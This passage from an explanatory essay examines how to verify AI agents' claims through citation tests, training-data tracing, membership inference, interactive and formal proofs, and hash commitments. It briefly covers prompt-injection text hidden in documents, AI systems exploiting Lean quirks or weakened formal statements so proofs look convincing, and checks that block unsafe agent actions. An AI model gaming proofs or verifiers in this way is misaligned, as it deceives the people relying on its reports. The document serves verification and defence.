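The agents that assembled the final reports made one of these errors in 17%, 31% and 93% of sampled sentences. The worst of the three systems ran on a small open-weight model. Agents that summarized one document at a time did much better, with error rates from 1% to 15%. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 85% of the errors in final reports arose at the assembling agent, but only about 31% of that agent's errors were unsupported statements. The rest were faults in the citations. A reader who finds that a cited page does not support a sentence therefore cannot conclude that the system made the sentence up. (The automated verdicts matched human ones on 76% of sentences, so all these rates are approximate.)

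Revision can make matters worse. According to *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), 68% of the reports that the research agent Sonar DR produced after reflecting on its own draft contained no citations. Other errors are easy to overlook. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a report in which OpenAI's Deep Research credited a statement to a researcher who had published on the subject, but whose paper was not among the report's references.

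### Proof-Carrying Numbers

When the statement is a figure from a database, software can do the checking. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a protocol with four steps:

1. The database returns each figure with an identifier, along with details such as the country, year and unit.
2. The model writes the figure inside a tag that contains the identifier.
3. The program that displays the answer looks up the identifier and compares the two numbers under a declared rule, such as exact equality or rounding to one decimal place.
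4. The program marks the figure as verified only if they match.

In one demonstration, the database listed the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412 percent, and the model wrote 5.69. The program required an exact match, so it showed a warning. A rule that allowed rounding to two decimal places would have accepted 5.69, and a rule that allowed rounding to whole numbers would even have accepted 6.

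The protocol's soundness theorem states that any figure carrying the mark matches some entry in the retrieved data under the rule, whatever the model writes. A check mark typed by the model is not a real mark, because only the display program adds those. Completeness depends on the model tagging its figures, since a correct figure without a tag stays unmarked.

The theorem does not establish that the entry is true or that the model's reasoning is sound. The protocol does not cover facts without numbers, and it does not yet cover figures the model calculates, such as ratios. It also does not check the sentence around the figure. A model could write that the Philippine economy shrank by 5.69%, or present the figure as Vietnam's growth, and the number would still get its mark. A reader would have to open the entry to notice the error. The mark also does not show that the model used the entry,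 because a model could recall a figure from training and attach the right tag afterwards.

### Whether the system used the document

To check whether a model used a page it cites, someone can remove the page from the model's context (the text it is given) and run the model again. Suppose the model gives its answer with a probability of 0.80 with the page and 0.78 without it. The citation may be correct, but the page hardly affected the answer. If the probability fell to 0.10 instead, the answer would depend heavily on the page.

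Researchers often compare such probabilities as log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit. The log odds fall from 1.39 to 1.27 in the first case, a difference of 0.12, and to −2.20 in the second, a difference of 3.58.

Removing sources one at a time becomes expensive when the context contains many. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random subsets instead. Their method splits the context into sentences, deletes about half of them at random, and computes how probable the model's original answer is without them. After repeating this, usually 32 times, it fits the equation

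log odds of the answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if it was missing. The weight *wᵢ* is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and this is why 32 runs were enough in an example with 98 sentences. The scores cost about 32 times as much computation as the original answer.

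A sentence with a high score helped cause the answer but may not support it. If the agent misread a function in the company's file, the method should point to that function, so an engineer could spot the mistake. The method is also good at finding instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. In tests with two kinds of attack, the hidden text received the highest score more than 95% of the time.

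Low scores are harder to interpret, because documents that repeat the same fact can each score low even when the answer depends on them together. Suppose five documents state the same fact, any one of them keeps the answer's probability at 0.80, and removing all five lowers it to 0.10, a drop of 3.58 in log-odds. Removing any one document changes nothing. With random subsets, a given document matters only when the other four are all missing, which happens one time in 16, so its weight is about 3.58 ÷ 16, or 0.22.

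Text that a model has already written can also hide its reliance on a source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If the tester removes the source but leaves the first sentence in place, the second remains just as likely. Likewise, if an agent takes notes as it works, its report may follow from those notes even after the tester removes the original file.

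The software company would need the operator's help to run this test, which requires the agent's full context and the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

### Citations added after the fact

Some systems write an answer first and then search for a document to cite in support of it. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design, since a document found afterward cannot have influenced the answer. The citations can still be useful to a reader who only wants to check whether the answer is supported.

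Other systems retrieve documents first and cite them while writing. The model may still answer from memory and attach whichever passage seems to fit, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes it as a critical but unverified assumption that the cited documents influenced the answer.

To look for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model built to cite its sources, answer questions from five documents. They then copied a few words of an answer into a different document and ran the model again. The model cited the altered document for 12% of statements if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else.

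In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B and added a control in which they planted nothing. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After they added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead. Citations shifted in this way for 9% to 15% of statements on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages.

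The control shows how a raw citation rate can mislead. When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the model had already cited for another statement, the model cited 79% to 90% of those passages somewhere in its new answer. Without the planted words it cited all of them, because the test used only passages it had already cited.

They also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers, with no penalty for wrong citations. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points.

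A shifted citation shows that the model chooses citations partly by matching words. It does not prove that the original citation was unfaithful, since the model may well have taken Ledger's name from the article the first time. Khan and Bhuyan also mention that the model may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage does contain the planted words. Removing a document tests more directly whether the model used it, because it measures the effect on the answer rather than on the citation.

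### Tracing an answer to the training data

Removal would also settle origin. A developer could train the model again without the document and see whether the answer changed, but retraining a large model to check one citation would cost far too much. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

change in the answer's loss if document *z* is removed ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

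The loss *L* is low when the model gives a text high probability. The gradient ∇L lists how the loss would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. The number of training examples is *n*. *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, describes how that loss curves around the final weights. A positive result means the model would give the answer a lower probability if it had been trained without the document.

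The formula treats the removal of a document as a very small change and assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which is at best roughly true of large models. The matrix *H* also has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which makes *H* far too large to store or invert, so researchers must replace it with a much simpler matrix. They also need a gradient for every training document they want to compare. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as intractable for training sets of trillions of tokens.

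Their own system instead looks for identical wording in the complete training data of the OLMo models, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes. For the largest model it supports, that data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. An index sorts the text that follows every position in the data alphabetically, so the system can quickly find the longest match for any part of a response. It keeps the matches that are long and contain uncommon words, and shows up to ten documents for each. For example, when a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the system found documents with exactly those words. Searching for matches to a response of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

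Liu and colleagues warn that a match between a document and a response does not show that the document caused or supports the response. Many documents may share a phrase, and the model may have learned the fact from one that worded it differently.

Program code is especially hard to trace this way, because programmers often rename variables when they copy it and each new name interrupts the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on renamed code. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results.

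Any developer that holds its full training data could run such a search. But if the data is secret, the result is not a certificate, because nobody else can repeat the search. Outsiders must trust that a reported match was in the training set, or, if the developer reports no match, that the search covered everything.

### Testing whether a closed model trained on a text

An outsider without the training data can still look for signs of training in the model's behavior. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) defined membership inference as deciding, from a model's outputs alone, whether a given record was in its training data. The most common sign is that the model gives the text an unusually high probability.

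Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this cannot convince a skeptic such as a judge. To interpret a positive result, the judge needs the false-positive rate:

P(test flags the text | the model trained without the text)

Measuring it requires versions of the model trained without the text. Outsiders can't train these because they don't know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and they couldn't afford to even if they did.

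Researchers have tried to estimate the rate from texts the model cannot have seen, such as articles published after its training ended. But those articles mention newer events and may differ in style, so the model may assign them a lower probability for reasons unrelated to membership. Zhang and colleagues explain why it also fails for an author to compare a published text with unpublished alternatives. If J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter", a model that never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it trained on reviews, news and encyclopedia articles about him.

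Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these attacks, which test whether a text was in a model's training data, often flag texts that merely resemble a training text. An accused developer could use this finding to discredit an auditor's evidence before a judge.

Zhang and colleagues show that a text's owner can avoid the problem by planning ahead. Suppose a forum draws one string at random from 1,000 equally likely candidates, such as "vR8xJ4tG", hides it in the code of a page, and never publishes the other 999. After a developer releases a new model, the forum ranks the candidates by the probability the model gives each one. If the model did not train on the hidden string, the draw was independent of the model, so the string has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. First place therefore gives a p-value of 0.001. More generally,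 the string's chance of ranking in the top *k* of *N* candidates is at most *k*/*N*. The test requires no retraining because the probability comes from the forum's random draw.

If a model that trained on the page would rank the string first half the time, first place is 500 times as likely with training as without it. That result would raise a judge's belief that the model trained on the page from 5% to 96%. The calculation is valid only if the string was drawn at random and did not influence other texts on the web, so the string should be meaningless and hidden from ordinary readers. The forum must also be able to show that it fixed the candidates and the draw in advance. If it tests 100 models and reports only the best result, the chance that at least one ranks the string first by luck is about 10%.

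A low rank cannot support a developer's claim that it did not train on the page, because the developer may have removed hidden text before training or the model may not have memorized the string. A high rank shows that the string was in the training data, perhaps through a copy on another site, but not that the model learned a particular fact from that page. The test also cannot cover data that the developer collected before the string was planted.

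For such older texts, Zhang and colleagues instead accept as evidence that the model can reproduce a long, distinctive passage that is not in the prompt. A summary of a book would not be enough, since the model may have learned the plot from reviews.

### What the file citation in the flaw report can establish

The company's engineers can read the file to check whether it supports the agent's claim. If they find the flaw there, the citation is correct, but that does not show how the agent learned of the flaw. A third party's log could show that the agent fetched the file before writing the report, but not that the report depended on the file's contents.

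The company can test whether the agent's reports depend on the file by asking the operator to run the same agent on two altered copies. In one, engineers have repaired the flaw. In the other, they have moved it to a different function and changed the names. If the agent reports the flaw in its new place and finds nothing in the repaired copy, its reports depend on the file. If it describes the original flaw in the repaired copy, it is probably drawing on something else. These runs show how the agent works when it repeats the task, so the company must still assume that it worked the same way the first time.

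An agent that first saw the flaw on a forum and then confirmed it in the file could also pass this test. A complete log would show the visit to the forum, but not a post the model read in training.

Dates can sometimes rule out a public forum or training data as the source. If the company's engineers introduced the flaw last week, in a file that has left the company's servers only to reach this agent, the agent could only have learned of this flaw from the file or from someone else with access, although it may have learned in training to recognize flaws of that type. If the file has been public for ten years, the company can confirm that the flaw exists and that the agent can find it by reading the file, but it has only the agent's word that it first learned of the flaw that way.

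## Answers that carry a checkable proof

If the agent can prove that the flaw exists, the software company no longer needs to know how the agent found it or how often it has been right before. This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051 takes a search, but anyone given 83 and 97 only has to multiply them. For a number with several hundred digits, the search can take many computers months, while the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second. After multiplying, a skeptic can be equally sure of the factors whether they came from an expert, a known liar or a lucky guesser.

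A claim may have a checkable proof even if its opposite does not. Two factors greater than 1 prove that a number is composite, but failing to find them doesn't prove that it is prime. Likewise, one input that crashes a program proves that the program has a flaw, but a million harmless inputs don't prove that it has none.

### Proof-carrying code and proof assistants

To certify that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw, someone has to prove something about all its possible inputs at once. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula showed how a computer's owner can demand such proofs from strangers who supply programs:

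1. The owner publishes safety rules, such as which parts of memory a program may use.
2. The stranger sends a program together with a formal proof that it obeys the rules.
3. The owner's software works out, from the program itself, a logical formula that guarantees, if true, that the program obeys the rules.
4. The software checks that the proof establishes this formula, and runs the program only if it does.

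If someone alters the program or the proof along the way, the check fails unless the altered program still provably obeys the rules. A valid proof of something else also fails, because the owner's software itself derives the formula that the proof must establish.

Proof assistants make the same kind of check possible for mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians, leaves the final check to a small program called the kernel. MIT lecture notes call everything else, including code that language models write, "untrusted search". The kernel rejects any nonsense the search produces, so a skeptic has to trust the kernel but not the proof's author.

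Kernels can contain errors too. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, points out that Lean has had a soundness bug. One remedy is for the skeptic to choose several kernels and run the same proof through each. A false proof would then pass only if every kernel had an error that let it through. A presentation by Lean (2026) lists four kernels, written in three programming languages, and anyone can build another.

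### An interactive proof, step by step

Some true claims have no known short certificate, but a prover can still establish them by answering questions. The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other, and the list of new names certifies that they are. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody knows a way to certify that two graphs are not isomorphic that is quick to check for all graphs.

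Suppose a prover claims that graphs A and B are not isomorphic. The verifier can test the claim as follows:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. It renames the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says whether the graph came from A or from B.
4. The verifier rejects the claim if the answer is wrong. Otherwise it starts a new round with a fresh coin toss and fresh names, and it accepts the claim after 20 correct answers.

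Let A be a path through four points, 1–2–3–4, and let B be a star, in which one point has lines to the other three. No renaming of the path produces a point with three lines, so the prover can always tell which graph it has received. Whenever the claim is true, a prover that can compare the renamed graph with both originals passes with probability 1, so the test is complete. This comparison may take a lot of computation for large graphs, but only the prover has to do it.

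Now let B be another path, 2–4–1–3, so that the claim is false. Four named points can form 12 different paths. Random renaming produces each of them with probability 1/12, whether the verifier started from A or from B. The graph the prover receives therefore contains no information about the coin, and no amount of intelligence or computing power can raise the prover's chance above one half. The probability of surviving 20 rounds is

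(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. This is the test's soundness. By Bayes' rule, a verifier that gave the claim only a one in 1,000 chance beforehand should believe it with about 99.9% probability after a pass. A dishonest prover can try again, but it would need about a million attempts on average, and the verifier would see every failure.

The guarantee holds only if the verifier keeps its coin tosses secret, since a prover that knows them can pass whatever the graphs are. A recording of the exchange would not convince anyone else, because the verifier could have told the prover the answers.

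This method works for far more than graph problems. Adi Shamir showed in a 1992 paper that an interactive proof exists for every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. However, the prover may need an impractical amount of computation, and a language model has to learn how to act as the prover.

### Models trained to prove their answers

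*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to train a model as a prover. In Transcript Learning, the model learns to imitate records of exchanges in which the verifier accepted a correct answer. This requires existing records, for example from a slower program that can do the task. In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, the model practices with a copy of the verifier, and training reinforces the exchanges that the verifier accepts. This requires no records, but the model can improve only if some of its attempts already succeed.

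The result is a Self-Proving model. Its verifiability, β, is the probability that it answers a question drawn from a given source and convinces the verifier of the answer. If the verifier accepts any wrong answer with a probability of at most *s*, then

share of correct answers ≥ β − s

because wrong answers can account for at most *s* of the acceptances. β is an average and may fall when the questions change. The limit *s* holds for every question and every prover, including one that knows exactly how the verifier works. A user with a verifier can therefore check the answer at hand instead of relying on an average.

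Amit and colleagues tested the idea on a simple arithmetic task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Such an answer has a short certificate. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, it is enough to point out that 21 divides both numbers and that

7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide the left-hand side, so it can't be larger than 21. According to PaperNotes' summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, the model reached 96% verifiability with a version of Transcript Learning whose records also include intermediate steps. In the other 4% of cases, the verifier rejects the attempt, so the user knows to ask again or look elsewhere.

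The experiment covers one narrow skill, for which people already had a complete and sound verifier. But Amit and colleagues note that developers widely train full-scale language models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a variant of the second training method.

### Finding an answer and proving it

A model may find the right answer, or even the right method, and still fail to produce a proof that a verifier accepts. Shu and colleagues used Merlin-Bench, a set of 100 tasks in three tiers, to measure how often this happens. An agent has ten minutes and one attempt at each task, and all the claims it must prove are true.

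In the first tier, the agent submits a single certificate. For example, to prove that a network of pipes can carry at most 200 units, it submits a flow of 200 units and a set of pipes, with a total capacity of 200, that everything must pass through. The flow proves that the network can carry that much, and the set of pipes proves that it can carry no more. The second tier requires an exchange over several rounds. It includes the graph test above with 24 secret choices, which a false claim passes about once in 17 million attempts. The third tier uses Lean, Dafny (which checks programs against specifications) and DRAT (a format for proofs that a logical formula has no solution).

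The table gives the average number of tasks that two OpenAI models solved over three runs.

| Tier | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single certificate | 36 | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| Several rounds | 40 | 21.0 | 9.3 |
| Lean, Dafny and DRAT | 24 | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| All | 100 | 62.0 | 41.3 |

In single runs, Claude 5 Opus solved 59 tasks and Kimi K3, the weakest of the ten models, solved 22. Newer models have replaced several of the ten, so the kinds of failure are more useful to know than the scores.

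Shu and colleagues examined one run of the second tier in which Sol failed 16 tasks. In 8 of them, Sol had the right method but no accepted proof, as did Terra in 7 of its 31 failures. Some attempts failed because the agent sent a malformed message or lost track of the exchange. Such errors occurred in 17.5% of Sol's runs and 45% of Terra's.

Giving Terra different kinds of advice separated the two abilities more clearly. Without advice, it solved 9 of the 40 tasks. It solved 14 with practical advice that contained no mathematics, such as to record the verifier's messages and leave time for the final submission. With a general hint about the method, it found a broadly correct approach more often but still solved only 9. It solved 22 when the researchers explained how each problem was constructed and suggested a strategy.

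If an agent can prove 21 out of 40 true claims and almost no false ones, a missing proof lowers the probability that a claim is true only from 50% to about 32%.

Shu and colleagues also propose a test for questions whose answer nobody knows, though they have not yet scored any models with it. The agent tries to prove a claim to one verifier and its opposite to another. If exactly one verifier accepts, the tester learns the answer. If neither does, the question remains unanswered.

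### The computer-checked proofs of 2026

The strongest certificates AI systems have produced so far are mathematical. Formal proofs of major theorems used to take so much work that few people attempted them. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI agents had written in 11 days.

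Checking a proof of that length is mechanical but requires a powerful computer. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at the proof, and his computer ran out of memory. He could confirm that Lean accepted it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the files in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because code from a stranger can in theory delete the checker's files. A software company that receives a crashing input or a proof from an unknown agent should do the same.

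In October 2026, OpenAI announced a Lean proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts reviewed the proof. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee's paper, explains that a computer can settle whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether it proves the announced theorem. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

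The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. No kernel could have detected this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the ideas. While the committee withheld the files for its review, other physicists had only the committee's word that the proof existed.

Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, also from October 2026, is a larger example of the problem of checking what a formal statement means. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, and the theorem is that a certain list contains all of them. According to Xena, the file with the formal statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means, including those of the sporadic groups, which belong to no family.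 Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and a sound kernel would accept no proof of it. But this argument doesn't rule out a definition that lets too many groups onto the list, because the theorem would still be true and provable, only weaker than the one mathematicians know.

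Formal proofs can also reveal errors that human reviewers missed. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) supervised agents that wrote 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days to prove a theorem about quantum computation. In the process, they corrected side conditions and error bounds in the published proof. They also had to guard against "statement drift", in which the formal statements move away from the intended ones during a long project.

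### When the formal statement differs from the claim

The kernel only checks a proof against a formal statement, so someone else has to check that the statement matches the claim in words. Xena gives two lines of Lean that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is not equal to *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is relatively harmless because nobody can prove the false statement. A true statement that is weaker than the claim is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept a proof of it even though that proof doesn't establish the claim.

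Sometimes the formal statement concerns a different result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of which came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, but someone who read only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

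Software has the same problem. Lean's presentation describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a data compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing any compressed data returns the original. The theorem covers every possible input, which testing cannot do. But it does not require the compressed data to be shorter, so compression and decompression functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. The translated library also passed zlib's test suite, which is evidence of correct behavior that the theorem does not cover.

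A dishonest or careless author can also make a theorem misleading through its assumptions. Contradictory assumptions imply every statement, so a theorem about "every version number above 5 and below 3" holds however insecure the program is. The author can also add the part that is difficult to prove as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Rute (2025), in a discussion on a Lean forum, estimated that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. He also warned that AI systems might exploit quirks of Lean to make a proof look believable, though this had been rare.

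A tool called Comparator, listed in Lean's package registry, closes some of these gaps. The skeptic writes the theorem, without a proof, in one file and lists the permitted axioms. The author submits a proof in another file, and the tool checks that it proves the skeptic's theorem using only those axioms. As in proof-carrying code, the skeptic decides what needs proving. The software company can do the same by writing the formal statement of a flaw before it invites reports, so that an agent can't substitute a statement that is easier to prove.

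### Certificates in model pipelines

A proof can also be valid and match the claim but start from false inputs. This matters most when a language model supplies the inputs. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes such a design. Its certificates cover the calculations that other software performs on the model's output once that output has a fixed structure, but they do not cover the model itself.

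Koomullil gives the example of a medical tool that splits its recommendation into separate claims and reports 95% support for them. One claim, that the patient's kidney function is within the range allowed for a drug, contradicts the drug label the tool retrieved. A score that counts only support does not reflect the contradiction. In Koomullil's design, the software records evidence for and against each claim, and Lean certifies that the contradicted share stays below a set limit. The software blocks the answer if the share exceeds the limit. A second procedure can instead drop the claims it cannot certify, log them and release the rest.

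In a test on public question-answering data with planted contradictions, the check caught every contradiction and blocked 6.4% of the answers it should have let through. A simpler measure of text similarity had to block at least 26.6% of those answers to catch every contradiction. In another test, an agent worked in an isolated file system, and the software permitted an action only if Lean could verify written conditions for it. This blocked 67% of the planted unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden commands, but fell short of Koomullil's 95% target. The Lean check blocked no harmless actions. The log showed which conditions he would have to extend, so the shortfall came from the conditions rather than from the proofs.

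These guarantees hold only if the inputs are right. In the medical example, a model splits the recommendation into claims and judges whether a passage supports or contradicts each one. If its judgments are right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one misjudgment, even if Lean has checked every later step. Koomullil states each such assumption explicitly so that a counterparty can reject it. He acknowledges that the certificates cannot catch a falsehood if the model repeats it consistently and corrupted source documents support it.

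One proposal is to attach a card to every answer, with one of four verdicts: certified, partial, residue (only the certifiable part of the answer) or abstain. Such evidence could also accompany messages between agents. A recipient would need to read the card's assumptions as well as its verdict.

### Claims with no formal statement

Most everyday claims, such as that a program does what its customer asked for in ordinary language, have no agreed formal statement to prove. For such tasks, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, train a verifier instead of writing one by hand. They use examples with known answers to train a weaker but trusted model to question a stronger, untrusted one.

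Training a verifier extends interactive proofs to many more claims but weakens the guarantee. Training can reduce the verifier's average or worst error on the training examples, while soundness has to hold for every input and every prover. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that in a similar, earlier training game, the equilibrium that training aims for need not be a complete and sound proof system. Their own protocols address this problem in theory, but a counterparty still has to test a trained verifier empirically, much as it would test a probe.

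Part of the flaw report can be stated formally, as "some input of at most 1,000 bytes makes this program write outside its own memory," and such an input proves it. The word "serious" is imprecise because it depends on who uses the program and what an attacker could reach through it. The company can agree in advance on a precise test to use instead. For example, it can hide a random password in a protected file and count a flaw as serious if the agent can use the flaw to read the password. An agent that guesses the password has almost no chance of passing, but the test will miss serious flaws that cause other kinds of damage.

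Even a perfect proof of the flaw does not support the agent's figure of 90%. An agent that privately thought the flaw unlikely could have submitted the same input, and so could a program that generated inputs at random until one caused a crash. The company can ignore the figure in this case because the proof shows that the flaw exists. But it should not conclude from the proof that the agent is honest or well calibrated when it reports something it cannot prove.

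## Proving possession of knowledge without revealing it

An input that crashes the program would prove to the software company that the flaw exists, but it would also reveal the flaw. Without seeing the input, the company can't tell whether the flaw is worth the fee.

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) describes a problem now known as Arrow's information paradox. A buyer doesn't know what a piece of information is worth before seeing it, and has no need to pay for it afterwards. The buyer can't return the information after inspecting it, as they could a car.

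Sellers who expect buyers to copy what they show may show nothing. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, in which many deals never formed because the founders feared that investors would copy their inventions. Patents and non-disclosure agreements help only after the misuse, and the injured party must detect it, collect evidence and sue. That is a weak remedy for the operator of an AI agent that sells small pieces of information to strangers.

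### Commitments

A commitment fixes a text without showing it. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Changing one letter of the text changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. The agent's operator can commit to a flaw report as follows:

1. It adds a long random number, called a salt, to the report.
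2. It computes the hash of the report and salt together, and publishes the result.
3. Later, it reveals the report and the salt, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

If the hashes match, the report existed in exactly this form when the operator published its hash. Before hearing the report, the company can use the same method to commit to a list of the flaws it already knows, so that it can't falsely claim afterwards that the reported flaw was on the list.

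The salt prevents guessing. Suppose the operator leaves it out and commits to a text that names one of 20 types of flaw and a line number in a program of a million lines. Only 20 million such texts exist, so an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes and find the one that matches. A random 128-bit salt multiplies the number of possibilities by about 3 × 10³⁸, which makes the search infeasible.

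A salt doesn't stop the operator from committing to many predictions and opening only those that turn out to be correct. If the program has 200 files, an operator that knows nothing can publish 200 hashes, each of a statement that a particular file contains a serious flaw. When somebody else finds a flaw in one of those files, the operator opens the matching commitment and appears to have known about it already. The company needs to know how many commitments the operator made. It can insist on a public list from which nobody may remove entries, and count every unopened entry as a failure. Since an operator could keep several lists under different names, the company might also require a small deposit for each entry.

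### Anthropic's ledger of flaws

Anthropic uses commitments on a large scale. Its Claude models search open-source software for flaws, and the company keeps a public ledger with a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report to the software's maintainers. On November 2, 2026, the ledger held 7,349 hashes, computed with the standard function SHA-3-512. After the maintainers have had time to fix a flaw, Anthropic publishes the details, which readers can check against the hash.

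According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, each hash covers the finding's title, location, description, and steps to reproduce it, plus a second hash of the file that demonstrates the flaw. The list does not include a random salt. This hardly matters for a full report, because an outsider would have to guess every word. But Anthropic leaves unknown details blank, and a report with many blanks would be easier to guess.

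Anthropic never removes a hash, so readers can count the ones whose details it hasn't published. It can mark an entry as withdrawn, for example because someone already knew of the flaw or because the finding was wrong. If it withdraws an entry before publishing the details, readers see only the hash and its date, so they can't tell why.

The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic takes them from its own records, and a date can be earlier than the day the company computed or first listed the hash. An outsider who saved a copy of the ledger in October can show that a hash existed in October, but must trust Anthropic about any earlier date.

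The hashes also don't show that the findings are true. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) publishes some of Anthropic's earlier commitments and notes that a commitment proves nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty".

The evidence that the flaws are real comes from six outside security firms that Anthropic engaged. By November 2, they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The confirmed findings include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The reviewed findings are not the same set as the ledger's entries. The rate may be lower among the 37,966 candidates that the models produced, because the program prioritizes the most severe ones.

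A skeptic may object that Anthropic chose the firms. The maintainers are more independent, and they had released fixes for 629 of the 5,087 findings reported to them. Anthropic calls fixes a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

The firms' reviews also show how much to trust Claude when it calls a finding serious. Their severity ratings matched Claude's exactly for 88% of 1,868 findings, but they agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings.

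### Proofs of knowledge

A commitment can't show that the hidden text contains what the speaker says it does. A proof of knowledge can do this for some secrets by convincing a verifier that the prover holds a secret with a stated property, such as being the key that fits a particular lock.

Cryptographers say that a program, called the prover, knows a secret if a procedure called an extractor could compute the secret by running the prover repeatedly and using its answers. This definition avoids having to search the prover's memory, where the secret could be stored in any form.

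A protocol by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr shows how this works. Suppose the company hides a secret number in a protected file to test whether anyone can break in. It also raises 2 to the power of that number, divides the result by 23, and publishes the remainder (written "mod 23"). The secret is 7, so the public value is 13, because 2⁷ = 128 = 5 × 23 + 13. Since 2¹¹ mod 23 = 1, the remainders repeat every 11 powers of 2, so calculations with exponents use remainders after division by 11.

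An agent that has used the flaw to read the file can prove that it knows the secret:

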